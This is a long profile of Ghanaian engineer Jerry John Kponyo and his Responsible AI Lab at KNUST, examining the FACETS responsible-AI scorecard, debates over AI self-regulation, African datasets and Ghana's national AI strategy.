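# Jerry John Kponyo on responsible AI and AI governance in Ghana

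## From telecommunications engineering to the Responsible AI Lab, up to 2022

Jerry John Kponyo is a professor of engineering at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST), a public university in Kumasi, Ghana. He leads the university's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab (RAIL) and co-founded the Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa) with colleagues in Munich. In 2025 he led the review of Ghana's National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan launched in April 2026.

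After Ghana's Cabinet approved the strategy, KNUST called Kponyo the "consistent intellectual force" behind it. FCDO, the British foreign and development ministry, made a more modest observation in a review of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), the programme that first funded RAIL. It found that African governments now ask the programme's university labs, including RAIL, for policy advice. Neither source is impartial, since KNUST employs Kponyo and FCDO helps fund RAIL, but FCDO has less reason to single out one professor.

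Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is fair, accountable, private, transparent and safe for the people it affects. A system can fall short of this without anyone intending harm. Suppose a hospital in Kumasi writes its notes with speech-to-text software that the developer trained on recordings of American speakers. When a patient whose first language is Twi describes a symptom in English, the vowels and rhythm differ from those recordings, so the software enters the nearest match it has learned, which is the wrong word. The developer may never notice, because the software would still score well when tested on more American recordings.

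The hospital is invented, but participants in a workshop that RAIN-Africa co-hosted in late 2020 described the same fault. Khan and Wright (2021) summarised the discussion in *RAIN Africa and MAIEI on The Future of Responsible AI in Africa*. According to their summary, researchers had tested the leading systems only on Western-centred data, and voice recognition performed very poorly on various African accents. They give no error rates, so this is expert opinion, not a measurement. In a talk reported by the Responsible AI Lab, Kponyo proposed policy frameworks to guide developers, attention to ethics from the start of a project, and the involvement of minority groups in design.

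### Career

Kponyo's doctoral research applied AI to a traffic problem in vehicular ad hoc networks, in which vehicles exchange data directly with one another, according to his KNUST staff profile, *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*. The profile does not list his earlier degrees or the university that awarded his doctorate. He is an associate professor of telecommunications engineering and has published more than 80 articles in journals and conference proceedings. His research covers intelligent systems, AI and the Internet of Things (physical devices that collect and send data over a network). Between 2016 and 2019 he was a visiting professor at ESIGELEC in France, where he taught postgraduate courses in business intelligence.

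At KNUST he headed the electrical engineering department, then became dean of the Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and later dean of the Quality Assurance and Planning Office, which comes under the Vice-Chancellor. *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo* (2025), a biography from the United Nations Economic and Social Council, still lists him as dean of that office. KNUST now lists him as director of its Office of Grants and Research, as does Lloyd's Register Foundation.

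He also leads the KNUST Engineering Education Project, a World Bank-supported centre of excellence for digital development and energy. The project is worth $5.7 million according to his staff profile and $5.5 million according to KNUST's website for the project. None of these posts was in ethics or law, and his partners in Germany brought that side of the subject.

### RAIN-Africa and the partnership with Munich

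KNUST's cooperation with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) predates RAIN-Africa. It began with the development of an all-wheel-drive vehicle for rural Africa and later expanded to water, energy and health, according to TUM's *A Responsible AI Network* (2020). TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) dates RAIN-Africa to February 2020. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Ethik zusammenbringen* (2023), an article in TUM's research magazine, Faszination Forschung, names Kponyo and three people from Munich as founders: Christoph Lütge, the professor of business ethics who directs the IEAI; Caitlin Corrigan, its executive director, who wrote her doctorate on natural resource management in sub-Saharan Africa; and Laud Ammah, a doctoral student.

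Corrigan explained the reasons in an interview that TUM published in August 2020. She said development organisations were turning to AI to reduce poverty, often without knowing how it would affect a particular place. A tool that makes administration more efficient can also worsen existing bias, and its effects depend on the local culture, politics and environment. Yet most research had looked at North America and Western Europe. She gave the example of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which her institute was comparing across countries.

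At the RAIN-Africa network's first online workshop, on 28 May 2020, Kponyo spoke of AI as the driver of a fourth industrial revolution from which African nations could benefit greatly, according to IEAI's *RAIN-Africa could not have been launched at a better time…*. He put less emphasis on ethics than Lütge, who warned that AI without ethics "won't fly", but he also told IEAI that the network had to look at ethical use "so that people are not disadvantaged". He has tended to present ethics more as a condition for getting the economic benefit than as a reason to hold back.

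Corrigan organised the events with help from colleagues in Munich and Kumasi. Kponyo organised and moderated a session on farming, which IEAI's *AI and the future of African agriculture* describes. In its first year the network held a kick-off event in Ghana and four online workshops. IEAI counted 25 speakers from 13 countries and more than 150 participants, who discussed food losses, health care and how to fit AI ethics into computer science and engineering degrees. The network also recruited ten country representatives and two partners: the AI lab at Makerere University in Uganda and FAIR Forward, the AI programme of the German development agency GIZ.

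Some of the discussions showed that the meaning of "responsible" is unsettled. Corrigan told Faszination Forschung that participants kept asking who gains from the technology. Some drew on Ubuntu, an ethical tradition especially influential in southern Africa that treats a person as inseparable from the community. On that view, an individual should give up some privacy if a health app protects everyone. Others argued for releasing a useful medical app quickly, even if it was imperfect, because patients far from a hospital have no alternative. A European data protection lawyer might call both positions irresponsible, but their defenders would reply that withholding care is also a harm.

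By 2023 Kponyo was describing "a robust network of at least thirteen Universities and organizations", in remarks quoted in Responsible AI Lab's *AI Researchers And Practitioners Urged To Develop Afrocentric Datasets*. That figure is his own and includes organizations that are not universities. Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL KNUST Presents on Successful German-Africa AI Ethics Collaborations* lists nine countries with representatives, including Senegal and South Africa.

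It is unclear whether RAIN-Africa is still active in 2026, though the partnership clearly outlived its first year. The network's page at TUM, IEAI's *Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa)*, describes its work in the present tense but lists no dated events. Kponyo moderated a workshop on AI for people with disabilities some time after RAIL opened, but Responsible AI Lab's *RAIN Africa Workshop promotes Responsible AI and Inclusivity* gives no date for it.

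### The book on teaching AI ethics

In 2021 the network's partners planned its most substantial publication, the open-access book *AI Ethics in Higher Education* (Corrigan, Asakipaam et al., 2023). Its seven chapters cover how African universities teach AI ethics and how they might teach it better. Kponyo was one of the four editors but wrote none of the chapters. In the introduction, Abraham Kuuku Sam and Philipp Olbrich, both GIZ employees, argue that AI cannot be separated from society because developers' values and assumptions enter the design, and that universities should therefore reach future developers while they are still students.

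The broadest evidence came from a survey by Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, Conrad Suuna and Engineer Bainomugisha of Makerere University, which covered senior faculty, researchers and heads of labs at 12 universities in Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa, Nigeria and Senegal. Forty per cent of respondents said their institution taught AI ethics inside research methods courses, while others said it was a module within machine learning or data mining. Teaching was mostly theoretical, with few practical projects. Only 20 per cent reported graduate students working on AI ethics, 10 per cent used an ethical framework when developing and deploying systems, and no institution reported a research paper on the subject.

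No Ghanaian university took part, so the survey is limited evidence about KNUST. The sample probably also makes the continent look better than it is, because the three researchers found their respondents through institutions already active in African data science networks. Universities outside those networks are unlikely to be doing more.

Laeticia Onyejegbu of the University of Port Harcourt ran a narrower online survey, asking whether universities offer AI ethics as a programme. She found that 88.5 per cent of the institutions did not. Her country breakdown adds up to 25 replies, 17 of them from Nigeria and one from Ghana, so the result is mainly about Nigeria. A university that teaches AI ethics within another course would also count as not offering it. Her explanation of the cause is more useful than the percentage. Nigerian universities must follow minimum academic standards set by a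 national commission, which include AI but not AI ethics, and a new programme needs approval from both the commission and the university senate. Lecturers who want to teach the subject therefore have to fit it into an existing course.

The proposals in Corrigan and colleagues follow from these different diagnoses. Onyejegbu wants the Nigerian commission to make AI ethics compulsory, with programmes of its own. Nakatumba-Nabende, Suuna and Bainomugisha want to base courses on the experience of university AI labs, which face problems of consent, bias and data ownership when they design tools to diagnose malaria or crop disease. They ask the labs to write up these problems as local teaching cases. Patrick McSharry of Carnegie Mellon University Africa also favours case studies. In his example, Kenyan teenagers and young adults liked the privacy of a chatbot for sexual health questions but lost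 patience when bots developed in American English failed to recognise their slang.

Other contributors ask whose ethics the students should learn. Emmanuel Goffi objects that Western institutions wrote most of the existing codes and present Western concerns as universal. He looks for a middle way that respects cultural differences without treating every ethical view as equally good. Ugochi Okengwu, also of Port Harcourt, reviews guidelines from the OECD, Europe and Beijing and calls for a common African framework. Her proposal is in some tension with Goffi's view, since he stresses that Africa has many cultures and doubts that one voice could easily speak for it. In the closing chapter, Gadosey Pius Kwao, Deborah Dormah Kanubala and Belona Sonna accept international principles as a starting point but want each community to adapt them. They give the example of smallholder farmers, who may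 have to rely on a system developed with data only from large farms.

### The founding of RAIL

By the time the book came out, KNUST had a lab of the kind the Makerere researchers recommended. Kponyo has said that the lab grew directly out of RAIN-Africa and that his team's experience in the network helped it win the grant. The team wrote its proposal in 2020, and KNUST's *A CAD $1 Million Grant Has Been Awarded To The College* (2022) announced the award on 30 January 2022, with Kponyo as principal investigator and scientific director. In March the lab took part in an expert consultation on AI and data governance, and by early May it had held its inception workshop.

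The university and its funder described RAIL's purpose differently. KNUST presented it as a "Maker Space" to close a skills gap and help digitise the economy, with tools for renewable energy, health, agriculture and climate change. It promised short courses, a master's programme in data science and machine learning, support for doctoral research, and work on policy for responsible AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which manages AI4D, put more stress on who should benefit. Its project record, *Responsible artificial intelligence lab*, lists aims that include research with a focus on women and responsible uses of AI that support the most vulnerable communities in Ghana, Senegal and the wider region. The two descriptions are compatible, but a lab could meet many of KNUST's goals by training capable programmers without doing much to meet IDRC's.

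The Responsible AI Lab set out a more concrete plan for its ethics work in *Responsible & Ethical Use of AI*. The lab would work with RAIN-Africa, KNUST's law faculty and its department of sociology and social work, and would seek a university ethics board's approval for every project design before work began. The plan does not show how many projects went through such a review.

IDRC lists the first grant as CAD 550,800 over 32 months and marks the project as completed, while KNUST announced CAD 1 million over three years. Kponyo gave the likely explanation when Matthew Smith, a senior programme specialist at IDRC, visited the university. According to KNUST, he said that reviewers liked the proposal but there was not enough money available, so Smith and his team approached other partners, including the German agency GIZ. The university's announcement also credits IDRC and GIZ with funding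 the lab jointly. IDRC's figure is therefore probably its own share, which would leave roughly CAD 450,000 for GIZ, although neither IDRC nor KNUST states GIZ's contribution. Ghana News Agency's *KNUST leads project for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* also lists the Swedish aid agency Sida as a sponsor. Sida was IDRC's partner in AI4D, so IDRC's figure may already include its contribution. The CAD 2.4 million on Kponyo's current staff profile includes later British funding.

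Accounts of the partner labs also differ slightly. KNUST named three institutions that would receive computing, research support and training from the hub in Kumasi: Université Alioune Diop de Bambey in Senegal, the University of Cape Verde and the Gambia Technical Training Institute. IDRC's record covers Ghana, Senegal and Cabo Verde, but not The Gambia. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that Kponyo's team visited satellite labs at the university in Cabo Verde. RAIL also began working with other AI4D labs on FACETS, a scorecard for judging how responsible an AI project is.

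## Scoring how responsible an AI project is: the FACETS framework, from 2022

Kponyo wants developers to measure responsibility with a number. "A quantitative measure limits subjectivity in evaluating AI solutions," he said at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States on 7 October 2022, according to RAIL. He also called for a standard framework for comparing AI systems worldwide. He repeated both points in an online seminar on 24 January 2023 and, RAIL reported, later that year in Accra at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting of African machine learning researchers.

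The name FACETS was in use before the Georgia Tech lecture. According to KNUST, Henry Nunoo-Mensah, RAIL's programmes coordinator, mentioned it alongside ISO 26000, an international guidance standard on social responsibility, at a RAIN-Africa workshop on 7 April 2022. Kponyo asks users to credit three labs for the framework: RAIL, the University of Dodoma in Tanzania, and CITADEL, which RAIL's pages misspell as "CITACEL". CITADEL is part of the Université Virtuelle du Burkina Faso, according to AI4D's *Interdisciplinary Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for Development (CITADEL)*.

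### How the scoring works

FACETS stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, ethics, transparency and safety. Developers consider these qualities at four stages of a project. In the Envision stage, they define the problem and decide whom to involve. In the Data, Model and Deployment stages, they collect data, build a model and put it into use. Envision counts for 30 per cent of the total score, Data for 20, and Model and Deployment for 25 each.

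At each stage, developers answer questions about ethical concerns, and a scoring guide turns the assessment into a mark for that stage. RAIL's *AI4D NETWORK OF LABS WORKSHOP ON FACETS FRAMEWORK* describes the process most fully. According to Kponyo's remarks there, the assessment covers bias in the data, the model's reliance on particular data features, human involvement in decisions, and accountability for the model. Developers can also consult "model cards" that describe each stage of the evaluation. Elsewhere in AI, a model card is usually a short document on a model's intended uses and limits. A project that meets the standard receives a green badge, and one that needs improvement receives a red one. Nunoo-Mensah said in May 2024 that developers can display the badge on any application, according to RAIL's *Data Upskilling for Africans by Africans*.

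Much of the method does not appear to be public. Kponyo has referred to a governing document called "FACETS Responsible AI Framework", but RAIL's descriptions of FACETS do not link to it, list the questions, or give the score that separates green from red. RAIL gives weights for the four stages but not for the six qualities, so an outsider cannot tell how much a breach of confidentiality would lower a project's score compared with a lack of transparency.

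### The projects RAIL has scored

Kponyo and two junior colleagues ran a workshop for the AI4D labs, where RAIL presented its examples. The lab's account of the workshop is undated, but the numbering of posts on its website shows that the account was posted after 26 October 2024 and probably before late June 2025.

The most complete example is AfroPALM, a tool that detects adulterated palm oil. Some West African sellers add harmful red azo dyes to the oil, and laboratory tests are too slow and expensive for local markets. Gyabeng, Tang and colleagues (*AfroPALM*, 2024) trained a neural network to recognise the adulterated oil in high-resolution photographs. Kponyo is one of the paper's six authors, so RAIL was assessing its own work.

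AfroPALM scored 80 per cent for Envision and 92 per cent for Data. If the total is a weighted sum, as the published percentages imply, the calculation is as follows.

| Stage | Maximum points | AfroPALM's score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Data | 20 | 92% | 18.4 |
| Model | 25 | Not reported | 0 to 25 |
| Deployment | 25 | Not reported | 0 to 25 |
| Total | 100 | | 42.4 to 92.4 |

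The project earned 42.4 of the 50 points available in the first two stages, which is a good result, but its final total could be anywhere from 42.4 to 92.4. If the green badge required 70 points, for instance, AfroPALM would need about 55 per cent of the remaining 50. RAIL described the project as complete, yet the account oddly leaves out the other two scores.

The missing scores matter because the hardest ethical questions about this tool arise when people use it. The team's custom network reached a test accuracy of 90.63 per cent, so it misclassified roughly one test image in eleven. *Afrocentric palm oil adulteration learning models*, by Agbemenu, Tang and colleagues, reports that a later version exceeded 96 per cent. Even at that rate, an inspector who relied on the tool alone would sometimes accuse an honest trader or approve oil that contains a harmful dye. A high Data score gives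 little indication of how the team would handle those mistakes.

The other two examples are less informative. I-SEE, which develops navigation aids for visually impaired people, was "still in the Envision stage at 68%". That could be a score, worth 20.4 of the 30 points, or the share of the stage the team had finished. RAIL described I-Wheel only as ongoing and gave no figure for it. Judging by its name, I-Wheel may be the work on AI-powered wheelchairs that a RAIL researcher had presented at a RAIN-Africa workshop.

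Nunoo-Mensah also applied FACETS to a system from outside Africa. In the January 2023 seminar, he took participants step by step through an assessment of ChatGPT, the case study advertised in RAIL's *Quantitative Approach to Measuring Responsible AI* (2023). RAIL reported the demonstration but no score. ChatGPT would have been hard to assess because OpenAI had not disclosed the full training data or the details of the model. An outside assessor would have had to guess at much of the Data and Model stages, which make up 45 per cent of the total score. The comparison of AI systems worldwide that Kponyo hopes for therefore depends on companies opening their records to assessors.

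Some of the lab's better evidence of responsible practice comes from projects for which it has published no scores. Kponyo described three of them at a masterclass in Accra, probably between June and October 2024, according to RAIL's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo shares insights on Ethical AI in Ghana*. One was an AI-driven mini-grid, a small local electricity network, for an island community. The team consulted residents before installing anything and obtained permission from the Ministry of Energy and local leaders. Such work belongs in the Envision stage, when residents can still change or refuse a plan, because a finished power system is expensive to alter. RAIL does not report what the islanders asked for or whether the design changed in response, so it is hard to judge how much influence they had.

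The other two examples concern later choices. For a crop disease tool, the team worked with farmers and built the tool in several languages. For an app for victims of partner violence, the team let users hide the app on their phones and log in anonymously. Confidentiality also helps keep these users safe, because an abuser might look through the phone.

### Does a number limit subjectivity?

A common set of questions can make judgements more consistent. If every team has to state whom it consulted and where its data came from, a reviewer can compare the answers and is less likely to approve a project on a general impression. But people still choose the questions, interpret the answers and set the weights. Two teams could test Kponyo's claim by scoring the same project separately and comparing their scores. RAIL has not reported such a trial.

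Khan and Prithula (2025) face the same problem in *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM*, which proposes a score for the ethics of AI training data. They call perceived subjectivity one of the key challenges for any ethics score. To address it, they derive the assessment questions from stated principles, and those principles from established ethical theories. They also rank harm to individuals as the most serious, followed by harm to the environment, animals and organisations. Because the ranking is explicit, readers can dispute it. Khan and Prithula also wrote that they knew of no significant work on scoring ethical quality. This was more than two years after the Georgia Tech lecture, which suggests that FACETS was not widely known outside its own network.

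RAIL has given no comparable reason for its weights, and small differences in weighting can change which project scores higher. Suppose projects A and B each score 70 per cent for both Model and Deployment. A scores 90 for Envision and 60 for Data, while B scores 70 and 85. A scores higher under the FACETS weights, by 74 to 73, but B would score higher if all four stages counted equally, by 73.75 to 72.5.

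Data has the lowest weight of the four, which is surprising given Kponyo's views. "The reality about artificial intelligence is data," he told MyJoyOnline when he asked other labs to test the framework. He could reasonably argue that Envision deserves the most points because a project with the wrong purpose will do harm however good its data is, but RAIL would need to make that argument.

A more serious problem is that a weighted average lets a high score in one stage offset a failure in another. A project could score zero for Data and still reach 80 per cent if it were perfect elsewhere. A medical tool whose developers took patient records without consent could get a higher total than a careful project with middling scores throughout. The usual remedy is to set a minimum score for each stage, so that a project with one serious failure gets a red badge whatever its total. RAIL may have such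 a rule, but it has not described one.

Developers also appear to score their own work. RAIL describes FACETS as a tool that helps developers assess their projects, and does not mention an independent assessor. Self-scoring matters much more when a team displays a green badge to customers, who have no way to check it, than when the team uses the scorecard privately to find its own mistakes, where an inflated score would mislead only the team.

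### Testing and revision

Kponyo has asked "as many labs as possible" to try FACETS and send feedback. MyJoyOnline's report of this is undated, but Homebase Tv reposted it on 16 November 2023 as *RAIL-KNUST calls for collaborations to test framework*. RAIL's *FACET Framework* describes a further project in which RAIL and other AI4D labs would score their own innovations and use the results to improve the method. This would produce more data, but it would still rely on labs assessing themselves.

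At the AI4D workshop, the facilitators discussed adding an evaluation of gender bias and recommendations for fixing the problems an assessment finds. The recommendations would make a red badge more useful. The lack of a gender bias evaluation was surprising, because RAIL's gender and inclusivity officer, Rita Udor, had said in June 2023 that the lab considered gender at every step from data collection to implementation.

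RAIL is well placed to spread the framework. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025) records a grant for RAIL to coordinate AI4D labs in 11 countries and credits RAIL with developing a responsible AI framework, though it does not name FACETS. The same review also describes an AI4D mentoring project for 13 African AI innovators, but the tool it mentions there comes from GIZ.

GIZ's method is easier for outsiders to examine. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) provides questions for each stage of a project and a separate guide to measuring fairness in data and models. Anyone may reuse and adapt them. FAIR Forward and the firm Eticas developed the method with experts from Africa and Asia. In 2023 they tested it on seven AI projects in six countries, including one that detects cashew disease in Ghana. They strongly recommend external assessors. The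 process ends in a report on risks and ways to reduce them.

GIZ's approach also has limits. Its developers tested it mainly on supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and say they still need to evaluate whether it suits generative AI. They also say it is not a formal audit and does not guarantee legal compliance. FACETS is quicker to explain and gives a simpler result, which may suit a small lab. For a buyer or funder deciding whether to trust a system, GIZ's method is the better choice at present, mainly because they can read the questions and have someone independent ask them.

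### The case for self-regulation

Kponyo had connected FACETS to a political argument more than a year before the AI4D workshop. He spoke in Kigali, Rwanda, on 14 June, according to The Ghana Report's *We Need To Understand AI Before Regulation*, at a conference that RAIL dates to 2023. IDRC and GIZ, both funders of his lab, organised the conference with Niyel, a Senegalese advocacy firm. According to AI4D, they expected about 150 researchers, practitioners, policymakers and others from their own AI programmes.

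Ghana's Parliament had just taken up the subject. About a week earlier, Haruna Iddrisu, an opposition MP and former communications minister, had called for legal rules on AI. He said the country had no AI strategy, legislation or ethical guidelines, according to GhanaWeb's *Establish guidelines for ethical use of AI to align with human rights* (2023). He wanted a council to supervise the use of AI and asked who would be criminally liable for a machine's error, according to DW's *Ghana debates regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). A young IT specialist in Tamale told DW that regulation was "backward thinking".

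Kponyo said lawmakers should first understand what they meant to regulate, from envisioning to deployment. He also said he would rather "self-regulate" than answer to an external body, because he feared that outside regulation would stifle creativity and get in the way of AI's benefits. According to MyJoyOnline, he urged people working in AI to learn RAIL's framework, almost certainly FACETS, and other useful ones.

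A legislator who does not know how developers collect data or train models may well write rules that burden small labs and miss the real risks. That is a reason to consult engineers and perhaps to wait, but it does not justify letting engineers supervise themselves once lawmakers understand the subject.

FACETS could give developers a practical way to regulate themselves. A team would answer the questions before and during development, correct whatever lowered its score, and display the badge when it finished. Funders could refuse to pay for projects with a red badge, and hospitals or ministries could refuse to buy them. This would put some pressure on developers without a new law. The completed assessments would also give lawmakers practical examples of what goes wrong at each stage.

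The main objection is that self-regulation works worst for the developers who most need regulating. A careless company can skip the assessment or score itself generously, and FACETS includes no known penalty for either. A badge also doesn't help someone who has already been harmed. If AfroPALM wrongly condemned a trader's oil, the trader would need a way to challenge the result and someone to hold liable, which was Iddrisu's question. Kponyo told the Deep Learning Indaba that at RAIL "responsible AI means customer-centred AI", but the trader might not be the tool's customer.

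Kponyo's worry about creativity deserves to be taken seriously in a country where few organisations build AI, but he gave no example of a project that regulation had stopped. A regulator could also use a scorecard like FACETS by requiring developers to complete it and checking a sample of the results. Two years later, he led the review of the national strategy, which proposes an independent Responsible AI Authority.

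## The case for AI built on African data, and the training to build it, 2023 to 2026

A team whose scorecard shows that its data is poor still has to find better data. Since 2023 Kponyo has argued that AI for Africans needs data from Africa, and more recently that Africans should train the models too. Both aims need skilled people and money, and much of RAIL's money comes from abroad.

### Kponyo's argument

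On 13 and 14 March 2023, the Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) and RAIN-Africa held a joint conference at KNUST, where they resolved to build "Afrocentric" datasets, meaning data from African people and places. Emmanuel Ahene, a KNUST computer scientist, made the clearest argument for them when he said, according to MyJoyOnline, that a model built on American data would not give him very useful results in an African setting. Kponyo's speech, as RAIL reported it, was mostly about the growth of the network and robotics clubs for secondary schools.

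Kponyo told the seventh annual Black in AI workshop in New Orleans, probably in December 2023, that AI needs Afrocentric datasets to make fair and accurate predictions for Africans, and that such datasets also prevent social biases, MyJoyOnline reported. The second claim goes too far, because a speech system trained on recordings of Twi speakers in Kumasi could still fail a Dagbani speaker in Tamale.

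In New Orleans, Kponyo also warned that expensive AI could widen the gap between rich and poor, and said developers should put the public good before profit. He wanted cheaper tools that remain reliable, but MyJoyOnline's account includes no method for achieving this or proposal for who should pay.

According to KNUST, Kponyo told the Ghana Data Science Summit in July 2024 that AI would change about 85 million jobs, a figure he attributed to the World Economic Forum. He advised people in both routine and professional jobs to use AI to add value to their work.

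In an undated MyJoyOnline article about a visit to RAIL's partner labs in Cabo Verde and Senegal, Kponyo said that protecting users' privacy would build trust and lead to further innovation. The article linked his remarks to a report that 36 of 55 African countries had data protection laws, but only 24 of those had an agency to enforce them. Fewer than 24 probably have effective enforcement, since an agency may lack staff or powers. His argument for protecting users' privacy is in some tension with the preference for self-regulation he expressed in Kigali, because a data protection agency is an outside regulator.

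In May 2025 Kponyo spoke at the United Nations Economic and Social Council's special meeting on AI in New York. He named infrastructure, data, talent and computing power as the foundations for AI, and started with reliable electricity and internet access beyond the cities. According to MyJoyOnline, he said that an AI tool, however good, will run into trouble where there is no infrastructure to deploy it on.

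By November 2026 Kponyo was calling for "sovereign AI designed and trained in Africa", according to GhanaMma's *KNUST launches AI winter school to advance responsible healthcare innovation in Africa* (2026). He was describing the purpose of the Africa Forward AI Clusters, which link universities in six African countries with French institutions. He also named commercial success as a purpose, which may be hard to reconcile with his earlier warning about profit if the people who most need a tool cannot afford it.

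The data claim and the sovereignty claim need different evidence. A company in California could use Ghanaian brain scans to train and sell a model that works well in Kumasi, and a Ghanaian lab could train its own model on unsuitable data. Proof that local data improves accuracy would justify collecting it, but the case for training models in Africa also depends on who controls the models, what they cost and where the jobs are created.

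### The evidence on data

Kponyo's claim about data is plausible, as the case of speech software trained on American voices suggests, and several people outside RAIL agree with him. Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu, who gave a lecture at KNUST in November 2025, said that models trained only on Western datasets would keep failing in African and rural settings, KNUST reported. The chairman of KNUST's council, Asafo Boakye Agyemang-Bonsu, has argued that medical AI may not account for differences in skin tone or genetic diversity, according to Focus FM KNUST's *Ghana Must Build AI Infrastructure to Avoid Digital Colonialism* (2025). Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, said research had found that image generators frequently associated intelligence, beauty and scholarship with white people and portrayed Black people negatively, according to Ghanaian Times' *Prof.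 Isaac Wiafe calls for human-centred AI to drive Ghana's development* (2026).

None of them gave an error rate for Ghanaian patients or languages, so their statements support Kponyo's claim but don't show how large the problem is. The size matters because collecting data is expensive. A few hundred local scans may be enough to adjust a foreign model that makes slightly more mistakes on Ghanaian scans than on European ones, but a lab may need a large new dataset if the model makes many more. Researchers could find out by testing a foreign model and a version trained with Ghanaian data on Ghanaian cases not used to train either model, then comparing the errors.

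Wiafe's group has the materials to do this for speech. In *Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana*, the booklet for his inaugural lecture, Wiafe (2026) lists a Google-funded dataset of more than 5,000 hours of speech and text in Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo. The group has also built speech recognition systems for these languages, though Wiafe does not report their accuracy in the booklet.

### Ga values and a Western ethics framework

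A code of ethics written in Europe may likewise not suit people elsewhere. Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024), in *AI4people*, examined how well one such code fits the traditions of the Ga, who live mainly in and around Accra. Ammah and Lütge co-founded RAIN-Africa.

The code, from a group called AI4People, has five principles. AI should do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. It should also be "explicable", meaning people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. The researchers compared these principles with writing on Ga philosophy, especially a 20-line prayer for a newborn, which the family says at the ceremony that brings the child out into the community.

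They found a high degree of overlap, connecting the line "may our circle be intact" with justice, for example, and a line about finding water in a new well with the duty to do good. The conflict was over autonomy, because AI4People gives individuals the right to decide for themselves, whereas Ga people, in this account, often decide jointly or turn to their kinsmen for guidance. A hospital app that asks only the patient for consent would satisfy the Western principle but might leave out relatives the patient expects to take part.

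The researchers interpreted texts and did not survey or interview Ga people, so the study cannot show what residents of Accra now think about AI. The prayer is also general enough to support many readings. Ammah and colleagues use its line about kinsmen to illustrate explicability and the avoidance of harm, and then to question individual autonomy. Moreover, Lütge co-wrote the AI4People framework.

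*Whose responsibility?*, a review of African scholarship, reports a harsher view. Many of the scholars it covers share the objection Emmanuel Goffi raised in the RAIN-Africa book, and add that global frameworks ignore or marginalise African values such as Ubuntu in favour of individualistic ones. They disagree with the Ga study less than it seems, because the common ground it finds is on broad aims such as fairness, and the main conflict it finds, between the individual and the community, is also one of their complaints.

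### Wiafe's lecture

Wiafe gave his inaugural lecture, "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana", on 2 July 2026. He argued, less strongly than the title suggests, that AI in its current form offers Ghana limited value because foreign priorities, datasets and assumptions shape it. Weak digital infrastructure, poor data, gaps in digital literacy and slow-moving education limit its use further. He said many rural communities need affordable internet access and reliable digital services more urgently than sophisticated AI.

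He argued that AI is useful only when it changes what people decide and do. His main example was flooding in Accra. He said Ghana already has enough data to predict floods but has often failed to act on it. A more accurate forecast would have little effect if officials did not enforce the rules and residents ignored the warnings.

Wiafe also pointed out that the informal sector employs 70 to 80 per cent of Ghana's workers but produces only about 27 per cent of GDP, which he took as a sign that most workers are not gaining from AI. That inference is weak, since informal businesses had low productivity long before AI. His own studies of minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors, mobile money operators and others are better evidence. The University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana's Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence* reports that many of them had heard of AI but very few understood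 how it could help their businesses. It does not give the number of people he studied.

Like Kponyo, Wiafe wants local datasets, better infrastructure and more trained people, and he thinks Ghana should build its own AI systems. His AI projects include a maternal health chatbot in Akan and Ewe and speech recognition for people with speech impairments.

Kponyo and Wiafe differ over where to start. Kponyo has called for "making AI a national priority with an AI-driven economy", according to MyJoyOnline, and treats electricity, data and skills largely as conditions for achieving that. Wiafe rejects the goal of an "AI-powered Ghana" and wants a "human-first" policy, in which AI matters only if it serves human development, culture and national control. If a city could afford either a flood-prediction system or more drainage inspectors, Wiafe's argument would support hiring the inspectors. Kponyo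 could reply that predictions would help the city decide where to send inspectors, but that would be useful only if the city employed enough of them.

Kponyo also told a technology event in Kumasi that AI could add at least $20 billion to Ghana's GDP, according to Responsible AI Lab's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Champions Responsible AI at Tech in Ghana Event*. He added that AI "can go very wrong" without guardrails. The lab's account gives no source for the $20 billion estimate and no date for the gain, and it is unclear whether he meant an annual or a total gain. The estimate does not match the national strategy's target of 500 billion cedis by 2035, which MyJoyOnline compared with a GDP of about 1.4 trillion cedis in 2025. The two sums would be equal only at 25 cedis to the dollar, far weaker than the rate in 2025. Without a stated method, the $20 billion estimate is not useful evidence.

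### What RAIL's training has produced

RAIL trains people at several levels, from schoolchildren to doctoral students. Its clearest result is at the doctoral level. FAIR Forward sponsored four doctoral students in computer engineering who were due to graduate in November 2025, according to Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Showcases Transformative Impact at Ghana Digital Innovation Week 2025*. One of them, Matthew Cobbinah, presented a related project in which RAIL, FAIR Forward and Ghana's agriculture ministry assembled a dataset of crop disease images. RAIL put the data online, and a competition invited data scientists to build small models that could identify diseases in tomatoes, corn and peppers on a phone. The winners shared 130,000 cedis in prizes, and Cobbinah said their models work offline. The lab did not report how many farmers use the dataset or the models.

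RAIL also took on six undergraduate interns in one year, five from KNUST and one from the University of Mines and Technology. Their work included a model to forecast typhoid, a test for early signs of Parkinson's disease and help with a low-cost hearing aid, according to the Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL Interns Conclude Impactful Research Projects*.

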